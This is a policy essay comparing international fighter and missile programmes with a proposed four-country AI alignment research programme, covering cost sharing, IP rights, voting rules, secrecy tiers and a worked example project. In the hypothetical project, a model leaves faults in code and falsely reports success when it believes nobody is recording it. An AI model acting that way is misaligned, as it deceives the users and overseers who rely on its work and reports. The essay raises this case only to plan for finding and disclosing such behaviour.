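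Dassault had built France's Rafale fighter largely on its own and did not want to teach a competitor how. It regarded its existing designs, such as its flight controls, as background IP that it could keep to itself. German politicians did not want to pay for an aircraft with technology that German engineers could not examine or modify. Dassault also complained that it was called the leader but could not choose suppliers, since Airbus spoke for two of the three countries, while Airbus expected to be a partner rather than a subcontractor.

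In June 2026 the French president and the German chancellor decided to drop the FCAS fighter. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, attributes the collapse to years of argument between the companies over leadership and IP. The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on an aircraft carrier and deliver French nuclear weapons, while Germany has no carrier and had ordered F-35s for its role in NATO's nuclear forces. A better IP contract might therefore not have saved the project. But if the governments had refused to pay for the design until the companies settled the IP, the companies would have learned much sooner whether they could work together. *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the programme had spent €4 billion without building a prototype.

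*Rafale* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that France has since decided to develop its own fighter. Germany has considered buying more F-35s, joining GCAP or backing a new project led by Airbus. In late October the head of Airbus said the company could join GCAP (Euronews, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). All three GCAP governments would have to agree to admit Germany, and Phillipson had warned that adding a partner during development would be "extremely disruptive".

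Dassault could be stubborn because it could build a fighter without Airbus. The largest AI companies are in an even stronger position because they already build and sell models without government partners.

| Programme | Main decision rule | Control of designs | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | The US leads, with some influence for partners | American control of the source code | In service, but late and over budget |
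| SM-3 Block IIA | Two governments agree, with Japanese consent for transfers | Each side develops its own components | In service after a delay of about two years |
| GCAP | Joint agency under a committee of three equal members | Joint IP, with a right to modify | In development, with a 2035 target |
| FCAS fighter | Governments and lead companies had to agree | Never settled to both companies' satisfaction | Abandoned |

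### Whether joint programmes save money

The usual argument for developing a weapon jointly is that partners pay for development once and then buy more units at a lower price. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared 50 years of American aircraft programmes shared between military services with single-service ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Expensive Joint*, the joint programmes had cost more, and RAND advised the Pentagon to avoid joint fighters in future.

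Lorell and colleagues blame the effort to meet different needs with one design. An aircraft that must land on a carrier needs a stronger and heavier frame, for example, so an air force that shares the design may get a heavier aircraft than it needs. The compromises also make the aircraft more complex and the programme riskier.

The study compared the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. These services share a government and a defence budget, so they don't argue about exchange rates or which country gets the factory, as partners in international programmes do. On the other hand, two countries' air forces may want much the same aircraft, and would then avoid the main problem that RAND found. The study is therefore good evidence that partners should not force different requirements into one design, but weaker evidence about what allies save or lose by working together.

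Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the total development cost of an international project rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop a fighter alone for £12 billion, three partners would spend about £20.8 billion in total, which is 73% more, but each would pay only £6.9 billion, a saving of 42%. The rule is only rough, and the saving is real only if each country would otherwise have developed its own fighter. A country that would otherwise have bought a finished aircraft from abroad might have paid even less.

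The F-35 audit does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows what a purely British stealth fighter would have cost. In 2013 the British defence ministry expected the F-35 to cost about the same as older types such as the Typhoon, or less, and the auditors found this too optimistic. Taylor argues that, for most major projects, collaboration is the least bad alternative to depending on someone else.

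Cost savings are a weaker reason for joint alignment research than for joint weapons development. Once one team has written a testing program, another can copy it for almost nothing, so there is no production run to make cheaper. Partners can save money by sharing computers and scarce specialists, but if they insist on one tool that suits every country's models and security rules, they may repeat the mistake RAND described.

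### Where alignment research differs

Engineers build a weapon to a specification. The SM-3's engineers knew roughly how fast and how high their target would fly, and each test showed whether the missile had hit it. Alignment researchers may spend a year looking for the part of a model that causes deception and then find that no single part does. They also lack an equally clear test of success, because a model that behaves honestly in a test may have recognised that it was being tested.

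The defence ministries that pay for GCAP also intend to fly the aircraft, so they have good reason to check that it works and to complain if it is late. Governments that pay for alignment research mostly need AI companies to use the results, although those companies did not order the research.

This difference is partly one of degree. The designers of a fighter for 2035 do not know exactly what it will need to do, so they leave room for changes. Taylor told the Lords committee that the GCAP aircraft will generate much more electricity than it needs at first. He suggested that if the Treasury asked why, the honest answer would be "I don't know, but I know I will". An alignment programme could similarly reserve computing time and model access without assigning them to a project. Finance ministries dislike paying for unspecified needs, but a team that finds something unexpected can't wait for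 next year's budget to investigate it.

Some alignment work can be specified in advance. Partners could order a secure system for running dangerous tests, or a monitor that must catch 95% of planted sabotage and raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless tasks. The methods of a weapons programme suit such tools fairly well, but they are a poor fit for open-ended research, because a contract that fixes the result in advance discourages researchers from reporting that they were looking for the wrong thing.

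### Arrangements that still work

Dividing the work into modules makes sense even when nobody knows what the research will find, as long as the partners agree on how the modules connect. In a study of sabotage by AI agents, for instance, Canada could write the tasks, Japan could build the software that records what the agents do, and Britain could develop monitors that read the records. They would need to agree on formats for the tasks and records. Each country could then keep some of its material secret, and Britain could replace a monitor without asking the others to change anything. But the division might no longer suit the research after new findings. If researchers found that the important evidence was in a model's activations rather than the record of its actions, the partners would have to redraw the modules, and the country with the obsolete one might resist. They could make this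 easier by reviewing the division every six months and promising no country a permanent share of the work.

Agreed access to source code may matter even more for alignment than for fighters, because researchers change their programs constantly. Partners should put all the code they write together in a repository that each can read, modify and run without permission. Each country also needs the test data and instructions to make the code work, and at least one person who understands it. A company's own model and training code would remain its background IP, so the agreement would have to state what partners may do with them. Partners should probably negotiate separately for the rights to use, inspect and change a system, because in the F-35 dispute Britain secured a promise that it could use the aircraft but did not get all the rights to inspect and change it.

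A joint agency that can sign contracts is also worth copying. Suppose four governments must approve each change of direction one after another, and each takes three weeks. Every change then takes 12 weeks, and a programme that changed direction four times a year would spend 48 weeks waiting. A fighter project can survive that delay, though it suffers, but AI models change too quickly for alignment research to wait that long. The governments could set the budget and the security rules, and let the agency choose the experiments.

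Terms for leaving should be gentler than GCAP's. A large exit payment makes sense when one country's departure could leave the others without an aircraft engine, but it might deter a small country from joining a three-year research programme. A departing partner would only need to finish paying for grants it had approved, keep protecting secrets and leave the others a permanent licence to its code and data.

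## A joint programme worked through from charter to publication

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada agree to spend £100 million on alignment research over five years. This programme, its rules and most of its numbers are imaginary, but existing institutions have tried most of the arrangements it would need.

| Institution | How money is committed | Who decides | Who owns results | Default openness | How a partner leaves |
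|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yearly contributions based on national income | Council with one vote per country | CERN, for its staff's inventions | Open | At the end of the financial year after it gives notice |
| ITER | Mostly components, in agreed shares | Unanimity on the largest questions, otherwise votes weighted by contribution | The member that invents, with licences for the others | Open, after time to protect inventions | After ten years, still owing its share of construction |
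| GCAP | Annual budget, with amounts set outside the treaty | Committee with equal numbers from each country | Joint, with few details public | Secret | 12 months after notice |
| BIRD | Endowment | Equal numbers of governors | The companies | Commercial | Either government can stop adding money, but the endowment remains |
| Technical Cooperation Program | Each country pays for its own work | Unanimity | Participants get a free licence for defence | Restricted | It stops contributing, unless it has signed a binding project |
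| Alignment Project | One round of grants | Expert panel, with some say for each funder | The researchers' institutions, with a free licence for the project | Open, with limits that vary by funder | It declines to join another round |

Partners keep the tightest control over money. ITER's members can settle many questions by weighted vote, but they must agree unanimously to change the cost shares or set the total budget, according to the agreement published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A partner finds it hardest to leave when the others have planned around its contribution. A speaker in Canada's parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, said that Canada had promised $550 million towards the F-35 and would have to negotiate a payment if it withdrew.

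### The charter

The United States contributes £40 million, Britain £25 million, Japan £20 million and Canada £15 million. The partners set aside £72 million for open grants, £15 million for secret work, £8 million for staff and reviews, and £5 million for following up unexpected findings. The open money would pay for about 160 grants at the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000 each.

#### Two tiers

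Every project starts in the open tier unless it needs secret material. *CERN for AI*, a paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues that preceded the detailed European blueprint, divides research in much the same way and puts interpretability in the open tier. It matches each tier to RAND security levels. The lower tier would resist amateurs and most opportunistic professionals, while the upper tier would also resist criminal gangs, insiders and most standard operations by the best state hackers.

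The lower, open tier would not be secure enough to hold a company's unreleased model, so its teams study such models on the company's machines and take away only their measurements. Those machines may not be secure enough either, since Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of RAND's five security levels. But a second copy elsewhere would give thieves another target.

The secret tier is optional. Under CERN's convention, a country chooses which programmes to join and generally votes only on those. With the same rule here, Japan could stay out of the secret tier and keep its vote on everything else. Before sharing any secrets, the partners approve a guide to what is secret. The U.S. Department of Defense and U.K. Ministry of Defence's *JSF IOT&E MOU*, an agreement on testing the F-35, also requires such a guide. The secret tier should stay small because running two tiers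 means paying for two sets of computers and some duplicate staff.

#### Money and votes

Each government pays for two years when it signs and for one more year at the start of years two, three and four. This keeps the following year's money in hand, so the programme can hire people for longer than one budget cycle. Finance ministries will dislike the idle cash, and a newly elected government may resent a commitment it did not make. CERN suspends a member's vote when the member falls roughly two years behind on its payments, but one year would be a better limit for a five-year programme.

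The board sets priorities and the budget, and a panel of scientists chooses projects from a common pot. Scientists choose because ministers are poorly placed to judge technical proposals and would be tempted to favour their own universities. Even the Alignment Project is partly organised by country. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects joined it through a Canadian research programme, with up to $165,000 a year each. A common pot doesn't guarantee each country's researchers a share, so Canada might pay £15 million and see its researchers win very little.

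Each government has one vote on the board, and a decision needs three votes. Weighting votes by funding would work badly here, although it would seem fairer to the United States. Under a simple majority, the United States could win with the support of any one partner. Under a two-thirds majority, it would need two partners, but it would also be the only country able to block a decision alone, because the other three together hold only 60% of the votes.

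Requiring unanimity would protect every member but slow the programme down. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review, cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations thought consensus rules made problems harder to solve. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory, because it is hard to design one that is efficient and also protects each member's legitimate interests. The three-vote rule protects the small partners, but under it the United States could pay 40% of the bill and be outvoted. It might well refuse to join on those terms, or offer less money.

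If the board cannot agree, the scientific director keeps the programme running until it does. The F-35 test agreement has the same rule, but its director is always an American official, so a deadlock leaves the United States in charge. The GCAP treaty divides its agency's chief executive and director posts among different countries. The alignment programme should do the same, and its first director should probably not be American.

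#### Findings, papers and departures

The institution that makes a finding owns it. All four governments get a free, permanent licence to use it for safety, and they can pass that right on to developers. Universities already accept similar terms, so few should object. But there will be arguments over what counts as "safety", because a developer could claim the free licence for a tool it wants mainly to make training cheaper.

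All reviewers receive a draft paper on the same day and have 30 days to respond. They can require the removal only of secret or confidential material that they supplied, and silence counts as consent. With a firm deadline, reviewers will occasionally miss a detail they would have caught with more time. If the paper describes an unrepaired flaw, the authors delay publication for up to 90 days after warning the developer. This delay may bring the results under American export rules until publication, so the programme's lawyers should check the control list when they write the contract.

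A marking officer, named in the charter, settles disputes about secrecy labels within ten working days. CERN's members can take unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice, while GCAP's partners can only consult one another. Neither method would settle the label on a draft paper that quickly. The officer can overrule a company or the programme's own staff but not a government, because no government would let an outsider declassify its secrets. A government that insists on secrecy must sign a written reason and identify the passages it wants removed. This requirement is a weak check, though officials may hesitate to sign a poor reason.

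A partner can leave on six months' notice if it pays its share of approved grants, keeps protecting secrets and leaves its licences in place. If the United States left at the end of the second year, the programme would already have its money for the third year but would lose 40% of its income after that. The remaining partners would have a year to find another partner or cut back.

### One project from proposal to paper

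In the programme's first month, five researchers apply for a grant to test an interpretability tool that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model is concealing something from its user. Two work in California and two in London. The fifth, a Brazilian doctoral student in Toronto, wrote most of the code and has no security clearance. The team wants to test the tool on a model that an American company has not yet released.

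One selection panel reads the proposal and approves it in eight weeks. Under bad rules, officials in the four countries would consider it one after another for five weeks each, taking twenty weeks in total.

**Contract and access.** The programme has already negotiated a standard agreement with the company. The agreement names the institutions that may take part and lets them inspect activations. The team signs it in four weeks. Without it, three universities and the company would have to negotiate ownership and access from scratch, which could easily take six months.

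**Approving the team.** The open tier has no clearance or citizenship requirement, since a citizenship rule could remove the project's protection from export controls. The programme checks the five names against sanctions lists and sends them to the company within a week. If everyone needed a Secret clearance, the Californians might wait 28 weeks, the recent average for American contractors. The student would probably not get one, and the team would lose the person who best understands the tool. Even under these rules, another American letter like June's could shut out the student and both Londoners overnight.

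**The experiments.** After 26 weeks, the team finds that the model keeps track of whether anyone is recording its actions. When it concludes that nobody is, it leaves faults in the software it writes and reports that the job is done. The team then finds the same behaviour in a model that the company has already released and that thousands of businesses use.

The researchers repeat the main test and, as the contract requires, warn the company and the four governments' institutes within a week. The F-35 test agreement similarly requires partners to notify each other of unsafe conditions as soon as possible, by email if need be. Without this clause, each university's lawyers would have to work out whether the confidentiality terms allowed the team to tell a government. That might take six weeks, while businesses went on installing faulty software.

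An American official argues that the finding should be secret because an air force office uses the released model to write code, so the finding reveals a weakness in a military system. The marking officer has two weeks to decide. The team used its own tool to find the flaw in a commercial product, and the paper does not need to mention the air force. The officer therefore proposes that the finding stay open and that the official keep secret which military systems have the problem.

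A cleared team in the secret tier then takes a copy of the tool and checks those systems. The student cannot see the results of those checks but keeps the code and the open data and remains an author of the paper. The American official could still refuse the compromise, because US law leaves classification to US officials and the programme spends American money. Without a marking officer, several agencies might hold the draft for 12 weeks, and the student could lose access to the team's results in the meantime.

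The authors write the paper in six weeks, and the combined review and final corrections take another five. With the two weeks spent on the marking dispute, 13 weeks have passed since the warning, so the 90-day delay has ended without adding any time. If the company still has not repaired the released model, the marking officer can allow one extension of up to 90 days, but the authors publish a general warning straight away. Under bad rules, a funder, a government and the company would review the paper in turn and use all the time available to them, which would take about 54 weeks.

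| Stage | Weeks under good rules | Weeks under bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 8 | 20 |
| Contract and access | 4 | 26 |
| Approving the team | 1 | 28 |
| Experiments | 26 | 26 |
| Warning | 1 | 6 |
| Marking dispute | 2 | 12 |
| Writing | 6 | 6 |
| Review and corrections | 5 | 54 |
| Total | 53 | 178 |

The paper appears after about a year under good rules and almost three and a half years under bad ones. The research and writing take 32 weeks either way, so the team spends 21 weeks waiting under the good rules and 146 under the bad ones. Under the bad rules, the company would probably have replaced both models by the time the paper came out.

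Few real programmes would have all of these bad rules at once, so the second total is close to a worst case. But a slow review alone would stretch the project to 102 weeks, nearly twice as long as it should take. The five-week saving on the warning is small, but it probably matters most, because the delay it removes is the only one that leaves the public exposed to a flaw that nobody has started to repair.

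### Objections to the two tiers

#### Secret work may attract the best staff

Capping the secret tier's budget would do little to prevent this. At £250,000 per person per year, £15 million would employ 12 people for five years, and in a field this small they could be 12 of the best. Juijn and colleagues argue that computing power attracts talent. But in one of their scenarios, the most capable new models are too dangerous to release, so researchers develop them in the upper tier while the lower tier keeps smaller models. Anyone who wanted to study the strongest systems would then have good reason to move to the secret tier and stop publishing.

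Many researchers dislike secrecy and would stay in the open tier if they could do equally interesting work there. The best way to keep them there is therefore to give open teams access to the same company models. The programme could also limit each researcher to a year at a time in the secret tier, although regularly losing experienced members will slow a team's work.

#### Markings tend to creep upward

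Officials may be blamed for a leak if they label too little as secret, but they rarely suffer for labelling too much. Computers that hold material at several levels of secrecy can add to the problem. Many follow the Bell–LaPadula model from the 1970s, which prevents users from reading material above their clearance and prevents programs that handle secret material from writing to a less secret file. The second rule stops leaks, but it also means information moves easily into the secret tier and comes out only when someone with special authority releases it.

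Small errors then accumulate. If a document has a 5% chance of getting a higher label each time someone reuses it, and nobody lowers labels, it has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 reuses.

Even a careful plan can lean towards secrecy. Juijn and colleagues leave interpretability research in the open tier, but would also create a unit in the secure tier to assess AI-specific risks such as deceptive behaviour. The team in the example has built an interpretability tool that discovers deception, and it is unclear which tier they would put it in.

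Labels should expire after a year unless an official renews them in writing. The programme could also adapt a rule from the ITER agreement, under which the council appoints an independent assessor every two years with full access to staff and records. ITER's assessor judges the management, but the programme's could read a random sample of 50 secret documents each year and publish the share that should have been open. The assessor would need a clearance, and governments would have to accept some embarrassment.

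#### The largest partner may dominate

The F-35 test agreement gives the United States three seats on its executive committee and Britain one. One of the American members has no vote, but the other two can still outvote the British member.

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. For some important decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them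 permanently.

Members also got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the system covered the globe within five years. Most votes were unanimous, so it is hard to tell how much the voting thresholds mattered. They may have encouraged the Americans to compromise before a vote.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, adapts this idea for an allied project to build very advanced AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most things alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. If the United States rejected one vote each, the four partners could use a similar system and reserve the higher threshold for questions such as moving a project into the secret tier.

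The partners could also copy Intelsat's promise to renegotiate by setting a date for new talks halfway through the five years. America's allies accepted a lopsided Intelsat agreement in 1964 because it was temporary, and the permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. But the United States had a strong motive to be generous in the 1960s because it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. It is less clear that the United States would give up votes today.

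Board votes would not give the partners control over the companies. The White House could still ask an American developer to withhold a model, as it did in September, whatever the board had decided. The other three governments can prepare for that by keeping some projects on models whose weights anyone can download, so that their researchers can continue working while the governments negotiate.
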